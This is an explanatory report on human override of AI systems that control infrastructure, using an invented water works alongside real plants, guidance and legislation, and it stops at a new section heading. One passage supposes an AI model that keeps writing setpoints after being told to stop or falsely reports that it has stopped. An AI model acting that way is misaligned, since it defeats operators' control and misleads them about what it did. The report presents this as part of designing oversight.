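# Human override of AI-controlled infrastructure, and who holds the keys

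## How automated infrastructure is controlled, and what it means for it to refuse an order

A human override is any means by which a person replaces an automated system's command with their own. Power grids, water works, railways and chemical plants have run on automatic control for decades, and their operators (the people and organisations that run them day to day) have always kept some way to overrule it, such as a panel switch, a handwheel on a valve or a password for the control-room screen. At some sites, AI programs now choose the target values for the equipment or move the valves directly, and people find a learned program's choices harder to predict than those of the fixed rules it replaced. People disagree about who should be able to overrule such a system, what tools or credentials they need to do it, and what happens when the equipment doesn't respond to them.

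In this report, a machine "refuses" an order whenever a person gives a command and the equipment does not carry it out, even if the cause is as simple as a corroded wire. The word does not imply that the machine intended to disobey.

### From sensor to control room and back

A hypothetical town water works sends 100 litres of treated river water a second to 40,000 people. Pumps lift the water to a tank on a hill, which holds about six hours of average demand, and the water flows down from there to the taps. A small dosing pump at the outlet adds chlorine, which kills bacteria and has to last in the pipes as far as the furthest house. People can become ill from the water if it contains too little chlorine, or from the chlorine itself if it contains far too much.

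A sensor in the outlet pipe reads 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The reading travels by wire to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet a few metres away. The PLC stores a target value, called the setpoint, which today is 1.0. The reading is 0.2 below the setpoint, so the PLC speeds up the dosing pump. A minute or two later the stronger mixture reaches the sensor, the shortfall shrinks and the PLC slows the pump. Most control loops like this one use a formula called PID, which adds three corrections: one for the current error (the setpoint minus the reading), one for how much error has built up over time, and one for how fast the error is changing.

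The PLC also sends its readings to the control-room system, usually called SCADA, the software and screens that operators use to monitor and command many controllers remotely. An operator there sees 0.8 and decides that 1.2 would be a better target. She types it in, the SCADA software sends the number to the PLC, which replaces its old setpoint, the dosing pump speeds up, and the sensor's next readings appear on her screen. Engineers call all this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office computers.

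A separate protective controller with its own sensor, called the safety system, runs alongside the loop. If chlorine rises above 4 milligrams per litre, the safety system cuts power to the dosing pump, regardless of commands from the PLC or the control room. It is designed to bring the process to a safe state, the condition in which the process does the least harm.

The operator can step in at several points along this route. She can type a new setpoint in the control room, switch the PLC to manual at the cabinet and set the pump speed herself, or work the pump by hand. The closer she is to the pump, the fewer devices have to work for her order to take effect, and the fewer people can give that order.

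### Where the AI sits

An AI program can join this loop as an adviser, showing the operator a number that she can enter or ignore. It can also write setpoints and leave the PLC to hold them. Or it can drive the equipment directly, sending the pump its speed instead of letting the PLC calculate it.

On power grids, AI mostly advises human operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options and people choose among them, whereas an ordinary recommender offers one answer to accept or reject. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* adds that grid operators already use AI to monitor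 lines and isolate faults. But *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that utilities use it chiefly to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Operators can overrule an advisory system by ignoring its advice, which takes no special equipment.

The clearest examples of AI that writes setpoints come from cooling plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings with a program trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that score well. The program chose the chillers' setpoints, and the existing controllers kept tracking them. When no available action was safe, the program handed the plant back to the rule-based sequence that had run it before.

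The AI that cools Google's data centres held two of the roles in turn. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that it first made recommendations to managers and then took over the cooling at several sites. According to Cooling Post, the AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and sent its choice back to the building. DeepMind (2018), the Google company that helped build the system, said that each action was checked against a list of constraints written by the operators and checked again by the local control system on site. Operators could leave AI control mode at any time, and the on-site rules would then take over.

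Reports differ on how much these systems save. Google's figure of 40 per cent dates from the advisory version, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted it for lack of peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a production data centre. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues report savings of at most 4.09 per cent over conventional control on a real cooling system. Their design is more cautious than most. Software tests each proposed action on a simulated copy of the plant, and an expert may then approve it, change it or fall back on a conservative strategy. They also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024.

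The fullest account of AI driving equipment directly comes from the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes, because neither the PID loops nor the plant's more advanced controls could keep the liquid level steady and recover enough waste heat. A reinforcement-learning program from the automation company Yokogawa now moves both valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the program was trained on a simulator, then spent six months making recommendations, which operators typed in if they accepted them, and then took direct control. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after nearly a year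 of field testing. It has now been in use for more than four years, with steam consumption reportedly about 40 per cent below manual operation. These figures come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, so they warrant some caution.

At Yokkaichi, operators can stop the AI and go back to the conventional control system, whose alarms and automatic interlocks stay active throughout. An ENEOS manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day run, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were apparently less sure of their permission to stop it than of their ability to do so.

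The nearest real counterpart to the invented water works is in South Korea. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a system that the state water company K-water has built at 43 treatment plants. Every one to five minutes, the system analyses data and sets valve openings, chlorine and coagulant doses and the running of equipment. A related program picks the combination of pumps. Staff who relied on experience and laboratory tests to set doses needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's summary of a presentation on the pilot plant at Hwaseong recorded minimal human involvement in chemical dosing and a workforce of 25, on shifts of four. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* lists no longer relying on manual intervention as a benefit, and it may well be one when a storm muddies the river. Shin's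 slides describe in detail what the AI may change, but not how the four staff on shift would take control from it.

In the invented waterworks, the AI writes setpoints for the main pump speeds and the chlorine dose every five minutes, and the PLCs keep the equipment at those setpoints. Pump speed and chlorine dose are linked because the chlorine concentration is the chlorine added per second divided by the water flowing per second. If the main pumps double the flow and the dosing pump keeps adding chlorine at the same rate, the concentration halves.

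Under this arrangement, the AI can overwrite an operator's order even when nothing has failed. If she dislikes the AI's dose and types in her own, the PLC accepts her number, but the AI replaces it within five minutes. To make her dose last, she has to revoke the AI's write permission, unless the engineers have given her entries priority.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) draw the same boundary in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* by distinguishing two kinds of human oversight. A system with a "human in the loop" needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a "human on the loop" acts unless a person interrupts it. The second arrangement shifts the burden of acting to the person, which is one reason CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

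### Stopping the AI, running by hand, shutting the plant

People who call for an "off switch" may have any of three different acts in mind.

A kill switch stops the AI program but not the pumps. At the water works, the PLCs would keep holding the last setpoints they received, which is fine if those were sensible. If the AI had just set the chlorine dose to 0.2, the works would keep delivering 0.2 after the AI was stopped.

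Manual fallback means running the process by hand or by conventional automation once the AI is no longer in control. Here somebody has to put suitable settings back into the PLCs, or the PLCs have to load stored defaults. At Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, stopping the AI and falling back look like a single act because the older control system was still there to take over. A treatment works that had scrapped its old control rules, or had nobody on shift who knew how to dose chlorine from a laboratory test, could stop its AI and have nothing to fall back on.

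Shutting the plant down stops the process itself. For a water works this can be the most harmful of the three options, though it sounds cautious. Suppose the chlorine readings look odd and a nervous manager stops the main pumps, even though a somewhat low dose might harm nobody over six hours. The hill tank can supply the town for about that long, less over the morning peak. Then hospital taps and fire hydrants run dry. Pressure in the mains falls, and dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks in old pipes. When the pumps start again, the operator has to flush and disinfect the pipes and test the water, and may have to tell 40,000 people to boil it for days.

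Stopping the pumps is sometimes right. If a chemical spill has reached the intake, the water already in the tank is safer than the water coming in, and its six-hour supply leaves time to find another source. Turning off the dosing pump is also a reasonable response to a gross overdose. The safe state therefore depends on the equipment and on what has gone wrong, and an emergency button that can only turn things off will sometimes make matters worse.

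### Four ways an order can fail

The operator types a chlorine setpoint of 6 and the concentration does not rise. From her chair, very different causes can look alike.

The PLC may refuse the order by design, because engineers gave it a protective rule that no setpoint can exceed 3. Some protective rules reject an order outright, while others trim it. The filter that Zhang and colleagues put on their cooling AI, for example, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one. An operator who asks for 6 and gets 3 can easily miss the change, because she still sees the pump speed up. Usually the rule is right and she has mistyped. But after sewage enters a main, staff may need a heavy dose to disinfect an isolated stretch of pipe, and the same rule then stops a competent operator from doing her job.

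The cause may be a fault. Suppose slime on the chlorine sensor makes it read 6 when the true figure is 0.5. The PLC detects no shortfall and leaves the pump alone. The controller is working correctly on a false reading; no rule forbids her order and no one has tampered with anything. Software also produces faults of its own, especially in conditions its makers didn't foresee. RAND warns that AI may make erratic decisions in emergencies that are poorly represented in its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen write that an automated system in a novel situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or fall back on a brittle routine.

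Operator lock-out is different because the equipment may be working perfectly, but its rightful operators can no longer command it. A password may have expired, the only administrator may have left the company, the supplier may have suspended the account, or an intruder may have changed the credentials. The PLC would accept a setpoint of 6 from anyone who could log in, but the operator can't log in.

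Last, an AI model may act against its instructions. It may keep writing setpoints after the operator tells it to stop, or report that it has stopped when it has not. This requires a program that can take general instructions and choose among many actions, such as an agent built on a large language model. The Yokkaichi program is much narrower. It moves two valves to keep a liquid level within 5 per cent of its target, and neither Control Global nor Yokogawa describes any such behaviour there. The operator may at first be unable to tell this from an ordinary software fault, but in both cases she starts by cutting the program's write access by a route that the program cannot reach. The difference matters afterwards, because engineers can repair a fault and test the repair, but a program that worked around one instruction may work around the next, and its own logs and explanations are poor evidence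 of what it did.

A wrong diagnosis can be harmful, because bypassing the automation is the right response to a dirty sensor but a bad response to a protective rule that has just caught a mistake. Surprise seems to be a poor guide too, since the valve movements that worried the operators in the Yokkaichi telephone calls turned out to be good ones.

### Wrongful refusal and wrongful acceptance

Any override needs a way to tell who may use it. Often this is a custody key, which is a physical key, password or cryptographic secret whose holder can authorise an override, a restart or a change. A wrongful refusal occurs when the override fails for someone entitled to use it, as when the duty operator's card does not open the cabinet. If it works for someone who is not entitled, such as a stranger who logs in with a stolen password and changes the dose, that is a wrongful acceptance. Entitlement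 depends on the order as well as the person, which matters for refusals by design. If an operator is authorised to set the dose between 0.5 and 3, it is not a wrongful refusal when the PLC rejects 30.

Reducing one error tends to raise the other. Suppose, in an invented example, that the works has two checks, a card and a code sent by telephone. Each lets a rightful operator through 98 times in 100 and an intruder 5 times in 100, and the two checks fail independently.

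| What the override requires | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The card alone | 2% | 5% |
| Both card and code | about 4% | 0.25% |
| Either card or code | 0.04% | 9.75% |

Requiring both checks cuts intrusions to a twentieth but doubles the number of legitimate operators who are locked out. Accepting either check almost eliminates lock-outs but nearly doubles intrusions. Results in real emergencies are worse than the table shows, because failures happen together. The storm that makes an override necessary may also take down the telephone network, so wrongful refusals are concentrated at the times when operators most need access.

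A better check can reduce both errors, but it usually has a drawback elsewhere. Requiring the operator to be in the pump house shuts out every intruder on the internet, but it also shuts out an engineer who can't get there because the road is flooded.

How strictly a system checks an override order should depend on what the order does. If a stranger stops the AI at the water works and the plant returns to conventional control, the town loses some efficiency and the operator has to work out what happened, provided the fallback works. Wrongly refusing the same order could leave a bad dose running for hours, which argues for making the AI easy to stop. A slower, more demanding check may be worth the delay for orders to shut the main pumps or lift the chlorine limit, because wrongly accepting one could leave the town without water or poison its residents. Using a single password for all these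 orders means accepting the same rates of false acceptance and false refusal for each, even though their consequences are very different.

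## The case for giving the operator on site the last word

If the waterworks sends out bad water, the duty operator's neighbours drink it, she takes the telephone calls and her employer faces the inquiry. Most people would think it unfair to hold her responsible for equipment that she can't take back from a computer program. Fairness is one reason to give her the last word. She also knows things about the plant that no sensor measures, and she can reach the pumps when nobody else can.

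An AI program's only information about a waterworks comes from instruments. When it receives a chlorine reading of 1.4, the operator on site might also know that the sensor gathers slime after heavy rain, that a contractor is digging near the main that morning, and that the pump house smells of chlorine, which it shouldn't. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

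With a working fallback, stopping the AI needlessly does far less harm than leaving a bad dose running. Those who favour giving the operator the last word therefore don't have to claim that she is usually right. Even if nine in ten of her overrides were mistaken, the arrangement might still be worthwhile if the tenth prevented a poisoning.

The strongest version of the position is fairly narrow. The operator on site may remove the AI from control at any time, without asking anyone, and run the process by conventional automation or by hand. A plant can give her this power without also letting her lift the chlorine limit or switch off the safety system.

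### Building an override that the AI cannot block

The parts are old and mostly inexpensive. Control engineers were using them long before anyone connected a learned program to a pump.

The most familiar override is a selector switch on the front of the PLC cabinet. At the water works it has three positions, marked AI, AUTO and MANUAL. In AI, the PLC copies the AI's latest setpoints into the registers (numbered memory slots) that its control loops use. In AUTO, it takes setpoints from the operator's screen or stored defaults and ignores any the AI keeps writing. This solves the operator's earlier problem, when the AI replaced her chlorine dose within five minutes. In MANUAL, the control loops stop working and the pumps run at whatever speed she sets on a dial.

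For this to work, the AI must have no way to change the switch or its effect. Engineers can let the AI's account write to only two registers, one for pump speed and one for chlorine dose. But if the switch only sends a signal to the PLC, anyone able to rewrite the PLC's program can make it ignore the switch. In a sturdier design, turning the switch to MANUAL physically disconnects the PLC's speed signal from the pump's motor drive and connects the dial instead, so no command from the PLC or the AI can reach the pump. This requires extra wiring for each pump, and most works would probably pay for it only on their most important equipment.

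While the switch is at AI, fixed limits in the PLC keep the AI's numbers within bounds. The operator may set a dose anywhere between 0.5 and 3 milligrams per litre. The AI gets a narrower range, say 0.6 to 1.5, and may move the setpoint by no more than 0.1 each time it writes. If *s* is the setpoint now in force and *r* is the AI's new number, the PLC accepts *r* when

max(0.6, *s* − 0.1) ≤ *r* ≤ min(1.5, *s* + 0.1)

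and otherwise uses the nearer end of that range. Suppose a fault makes the AI write 2.4 when the setpoint is 1.0. The PLC uses 1.1 and raises an alarm. If the AI keeps writing 2.4 every five minutes, the setpoint reaches 1.5 on the fifth write, twenty minutes after the first, and stays there. The operator has had twenty minutes to look into it, and the dose never came near the level of 4 at which the safety system cuts in.

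Limits on individual values can miss a bad combination. Suppose the dosing pump can add at most 150 milligrams of chlorine a second, and that a setpoint of 1.5 milligrams per litre and a flow of 200 litres a second are each within bounds. Together they require 300 milligrams a second. The pump can supply only half of that, so the concentration settles at 0.75 milligrams per litre on a day when dirty river water may need the full 1.5. The engineers therefore have to add a rule that setpoint multiplied by flow may not exceed 150. Nobody can be sure of having thought of every such combination, which is one reason to keep a person who can intervene as well as a set of limits.

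A heartbeat timer covers the case in which the AI stops communicating. Each time the AI finishes a calculation, it adds one to a counter in the PLC. The PLC runs a timer that resets whenever the counter changes. If the timer reaches eleven minutes, the AI has missed two rounds in a row, and the PLC stops using its setpoints, loads the stored defaults and sounds an alarm. The number has to change because a crashed program can leave a fixed "I am alive" signal in the register indefinitely. It has to change only after a completed calculation because a small part of the software may otherwise keep counting when the part that chooses the dose has frozen.

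An eleven-minute timer suits a water works with six hours of supply in its hill tank, but equipment that steadies the frequency of a power grid would need a far shorter one, which would produce more false alarms. When the timer runs out, the PLC should hand over to conventional automation rather than to a person, because at three in the morning there may be nobody in the room. A heartbeat also doesn't show that a program's decisions are sound, since a program that writes absurd doses on schedule passes the test every time.

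To have the last word, the operator needs a stop circuit that doesn't pass through the software it stops. A red button next to the selector switch is wired into a circuit whose current holds a relay closed. The relay's contacts carry the connection between the AI's computer and the programmable logic controller (PLC). When she presses the button, the current stops and the relay opens, breaking that connection. A second contact on the button tells the PLC to load its defaults at once, so she needn't wait for the heartbeat timer. The AI may still be running, perhaps in a supplier's data centre, but it no longer controls anything at the works.

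Because the AI stays connected only while current flows through the circuit, a broken wire or a dead power supply disconnects it too. Such faults may stop the AI needlessly, but that is less harmful than being unable to stop it. A stop button on the AI's own screen is more likely to fail when needed, because pressing it sends a request to the same program the operator wants to stop, and a crashed program may never process the request.

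Stopping a pump is a separate act from disconnecting the AI, and how it should happen depends on the pump. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motor goes off at once | The dosing pump during a gross overdose |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then power goes off | The main pumps when a chemical spill reaches the intake |
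| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and power stays on | The main pumps at night, when the hill tank is full |

The small dosing pump can safely take a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once. The main pumps push 100 litres a second uphill, and if they lose power suddenly, the water slows, runs back and sends a pressure wave through the main that can burst it. A category 1 stop slows them over a minute or so, closes the outlet valve and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the pumps can restart within seconds if a fire crew opens a hydrant. That suits an ordinary pause, but not an emergency or a mechanic with his hands in the pump, because the motor could start again. The standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

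An operator who takes over from the automation also has to avoid causing a sudden change in the plant. Suppose the dosing pump is running at 60 per cent speed and the manual dial is set to 20. If the pump went straight to the dial's setting, turning the switch to MANUAL would cut the dose by two thirds. Engineers prevent this by making the manual setting follow the pump's actual speed while the automation is in control. When the operator turns the switch, the pump stays at 60 per cent until she changes the speed.

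When control returns to automatic, the PLC resets the accumulated correction in the PID formula so that the dose doesn't jump. Suppose the pump is running at 60 per cent and the chlorine is 0.2 milligrams per litre below its setpoint. The correction for the present error is 50 percentage points for each milligram per litre, which gives 10. If the accumulated correction kept its old value of 20, and the correction for the rate of change were zero, the PLC would set the pump to 10 + 20 = 30 per cent and halve the dose. The PLC instead resets the accumulated correction to 60 − 10 = 50, which keeps the pump at 60 per cent. The loop then corrects the remaining error gradually.

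A smooth transfer has a drawback in an emergency because it preserves the AI's last action. If the AI had set the dosing pump to the wrong speed, the pump stays at that speed until the operator changes it. For that reason, the stop button at the water works loads known defaults, while the selector switch keeps the current settings. All of these parts depend on the PLC and its wiring, and attacks and power cuts have tested what happens when those fail.

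### Manual controls in nuclear plants

The version of this idea that applies to American nuclear reactors is probably the firmest in any industry. A reactor's protection system shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit. Plants run several copies of the system side by side so that one failed computer does no harm. Digital copies may all run the same software, in which case a single programming error can disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

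In 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, adopted a policy to guard against errors in reactors' safety computers. It requires the main control room to have displays and controls that let operators start the critical safety functions by hand. These must be independent of the safety computers, so that a manual command doesn't travel through them, and diverse from them, meaning that the manual equipment doesn't share their design and is unlikely to contain the same error. The Commission revised the policy in 2023, and an applicant may now propose a different approach if its plant would be comparably safe.

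A plant could easily meet half of this rule and think it had met all of it. A second operator screen on its own network cable is independent of the first, but if both run the same SCADA software, one faulty update can blank them both. The red button and relay meet both halves of the rule because they are different in kind from anything that runs the AI.

The policy also covers displays, which people who ask for an off switch tend to forget. If slime on the chlorine sensor causes a false reading on her screen, an operator may do the wrong thing even with perfect manual controls. The cheapest diverse display at a water works is a hand-held kit for testing water from a tap.

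Nuclear practice only partly supports giving the operator the last word. The manual controls let a crew start a safety function that the computers have failed to start, but the policy doesn't require a button to block a shutdown that the computers have correctly begun. It also relies on having a trained crew in the control room around the clock, which a small town's water works often can't afford.

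### The guidance of December 2025

For infrastructure in general, the closest thing to an agreed view among governments is the guide from CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection of people and property from the physical process. Most of its practical advice follows from that principle.

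They ask operators to provide a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation for every process that uses AI. They also ask operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs drop below a performance standard, and to include in their emergency plans how staff can bypass or replace the AI. Besides installing the red button, the water works would have to decide which readings justify pressing it, store sensible defaults in the PLCs and write down the procedure.

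The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But they don't advise banning it, and the guide sets no numerical limit. The Yokkaichi plant and the Korean treatment works would presumably have to justify their arrangements under this advice, though not necessarily give them up.

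The agencies also prefer that plants send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network, and this recommendation may affect design more. An AI on the far side of a one-way link can advise the operator but can't write setpoints. If a plant's AI is to write setpoints every five minutes, the plant needs an inbound path and has to guard it.

The guide is blunter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology because they can fabricate plausible but false information. It predicts that language models will be used in business offices, on exported data, with simpler predictive models nearer the equipment. An operator could reasonably ask a language model to summarise last night's alarms, but she should not let it decide whether to cut off the chlorine.

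The agencies also noticed that AI is increasingly built into other products, including some control devices, and that it may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to have the contract set out when such features can be turned on and off, with the operator in control, and to ask whether the equipment can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If the water works buys a motor drive that adjusts its own speed, it should find out before signing whether the drive still turns the pump with that feature disabled. This advice is much easier to follow before the purchase than after it.

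The guide is voluntary and does not override existing law. Inspectors cannot fine a waterworks for ignoring it, though a court might one day use it to judge what a careful operator would have done.

### Three attempts to put it into law

Legislators in Montana, California and the European Union have each tried to require some form of human control over infrastructure AI, but they differ on who bears the duty and what it involves.

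| Text | Who has the duty | What they must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212, as introduced | The organisation using the AI | Be able to disable the AI and return to human control; test a fallback plan | Amended before it passed |
| Montana SB 212, as enacted | The same, for a narrower class of AI | Write a risk management policy | In force since April 2025 |
| California SB 833 | State agencies | Monitor the AI in real time; approve its actions in advance, with an exception | Held in committee in August 2026 |
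| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The company that brings the AI system to market | Design it so that people can override and stop it | Applies to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |

The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) came closest to the strongest form of this position. It covered any critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled "in whole or in part". Whoever deployed the AI had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause and, each year, test a plan for running the facility without the AI. The bill treated stopping the AI as separate from stopping the facility, but it didn't define a reasonable time or specify whether the person at the controls had to be on site.

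Lawmakers removed all of this. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer must now develop a reasonable risk management policy, but can wait until after deploying the system to do so. The policy has to consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the American standards institute NIST. That framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, but the law doesn't require the deployer to install one. A plan the deployer has already written under federal rules also counts.

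The Montana Legislature also reduced the range of systems covered. The final duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase the legislature left undefined, and it excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". A lawyer for the water works could argue that holding a chlorine level is such a task. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis written just after the governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, described the result as "a pretty narrow safety requirement".

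The rest of the Act may matter more for anyone who hopes to restore the duty. Its main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computers, and any government restriction that infringes that right must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The introduced bill's examples of such an interest included ensuring that people could shut down an infrastructure AI and return the facility to human control. The enacted text lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could still accept the old example. But a Montana county that wanted to require a shutdown button at its water works would have to argue that the interest is compelling, because the enacted text doesn't list it.

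California's SB 833 took another approach and tried to require human approval for each AI decision. Its earliest version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), only declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. By July 2025, the bill required human oversight instead. Under the text set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a human must monitor the AI's operation in real time and review and approve any plan or action before the AI carries it out. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

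Two clauses made the bill weaker than it sounds. It applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered a town's own water works or a private power company. And if an agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The bill set no interval for those reviews. It also didn't expressly require agencies to be able to switch the AI off, so an agency using the exception would have had someone watching the AI in real time with no guarantee that this person could intervene.

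SB 833 passed the Senate 37 to 0 and its first Assembly committee 15 to 0. Industry groups had objected mainly to a reporting scheme that McNerney agreed to remove. Cost seems to have been a larger obstacle. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might spend tens of millions of dollars a year on compliance, including $4.6 million that the state's emergency office expected to spend in the first year. The state fire agency reported that it already had people overseeing its AI tools and could not say what that cost. On 13 August 2026 a committee considered the bill again and, according to CalMatters, held it "under submission", which usually ends a bill's chances. The legislature's deadline for passing bills in that session expired at the end of the month.

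Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts the main burden on suppliers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires those people to be on site or to approve each action by an infrastructure AI, so neither runs into the difficulty that the Californian bills did.

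It is less certain that Article 14 would protect the water works. The Act treats AI in this field as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Its preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example, and describes such components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. An AI that chooses the chlorine dose to save money doesn't fit that description very well. But the Act's general definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health, as a bad dose plainly does. A supplier would have an incentive to rely on the preamble rather than the general definition.

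Nobody has to settle the point yet, because the duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, have been postponed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) records that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of high-risk systems that includes critical infrastructure. The amendments also remove machinery products from the Act's direct reach. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI under the separate machinery rules. A supplier that sells an AI as part of a pump may therefore have to consult different rules from one that sells it as control-room software.

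None of the three has yet given operators an enforceable right to an override. They have to rely on industry rules, the contract with the supplier and the engineers' decision to fit a switch.

### Approval at machine speed

Requiring a person to approve every action defeats the purpose of some automated systems. *SB 1011* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) gives two examples that don't involve modern AI. An automatic recloser on a power line detects a fault, cuts the current, and restores it if the fault has gone. An automatic shut-off valve on a gas pipe closes when the pressure changes or an earthquake sensor trips. Both exist because a person would be too slow. If the valve had to wait for an engineer to approve the closure, gas would escape from a broken pipe in the meantime.

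DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that SB 1011 was McNerney's second attempt, after SB 833 stalled. The bill required gas and electricity companies to let qualified staff override or change an automated system's output. But its first version also required human approval for every output of a "high-risk" system, and defined such systems broadly enough to include reclosers, shut-off valves and ordinary SCADA software. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the result "a de-facto ban".

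One answer is a more careful definition, which McNerney tried. The May version covered only AI models and let the state's utilities regulator decide where human review was needed, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the new definition still took in power-plant controls and outage software that utilities had used for decades. On 28 May, McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and it was still there at the end of August. A careful definition would exclude the recloser, but the objection would still apply to any learned program that acts just as fast.

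At the water works, the problem is repetition rather than speed. The AI writes every five minutes, or 288 rounds a day. A person could check each round in half a minute, but checking them all would take nearly two and a half hours, spread over the day and night. After a week she would have approved 2,016 rounds, nearly all of them sensible. She would be unlikely to read the next one with much attention, and approval given that way adds little judgement to the AI's decision.

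The better reply is to have the operator and her colleagues approve the limits within which the AI may act: the range from 0.6 to 1.5, the largest step, and the rule about setpoint and flow. The PLC then enforces those limits at whatever speed the AI works, and the operator can still take the plant back at any moment. The CISA guide suggests something similar for AI that alters control logic: safety thresholds and separate sensor readings that create points where a person steps in. Rare orders with serious consequences, such as stopping the main pumps, can still wait for her consent, because six hours of water in the tank usually leaves time to ask.

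Prior approval also works well for a limited period, such as the six-month trial at Yokkaichi. SB 1011 would at first have required eighteen months of this, with people checking every change. Such a trial shows the staff how the program behaves in different seasons, and it ends before approving becomes a habit. The staff still won't know how the program would behave in a flood that didn't happen during the trial.

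This reply gives up something the Californian bills were trying to protect, because a program that acts within limits can still act badly for a while before anyone notices. That is acceptable only if the harm is small or slow enough for a person to correct, as it is with chlorine at 1.5 instead of 1.0. If a single permitted action could do serious damage within seconds, the limits have to be tight enough to prevent it, or the AI shouldn't have control.

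In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that laws such as Article 14 and SB 833 require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. People who watch a reliable machine stop paying attention, so these laws require vigilance when people are least able to maintain it. The overseer then becomes what he calls a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a badly designed system. His example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

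If Htin is right, the argument from responsibility can be reversed. An employer could give the operator a red button mainly so that it can hold her responsible after an accident for not pressing it. Htin would also require the organisation using the AI to design the operator's job around what people can do and to train her on the system's failures. The developer would have to show that the system is robust and that people can oversee it. How quickly and how well people take over is an empirical question, but his proposal strengthens the case for giving the operator the last word even if people do better than he expects.

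A plant can also easily add a protection that none of the three laws contains, to spare its staff the doubt that the Yokkaichi operators felt. It can tell them in writing that they may take control from the AI whenever they are uneasy, and that nobody will discipline them if the AI turns out to have been right.

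## The case for machines that refuse some orders

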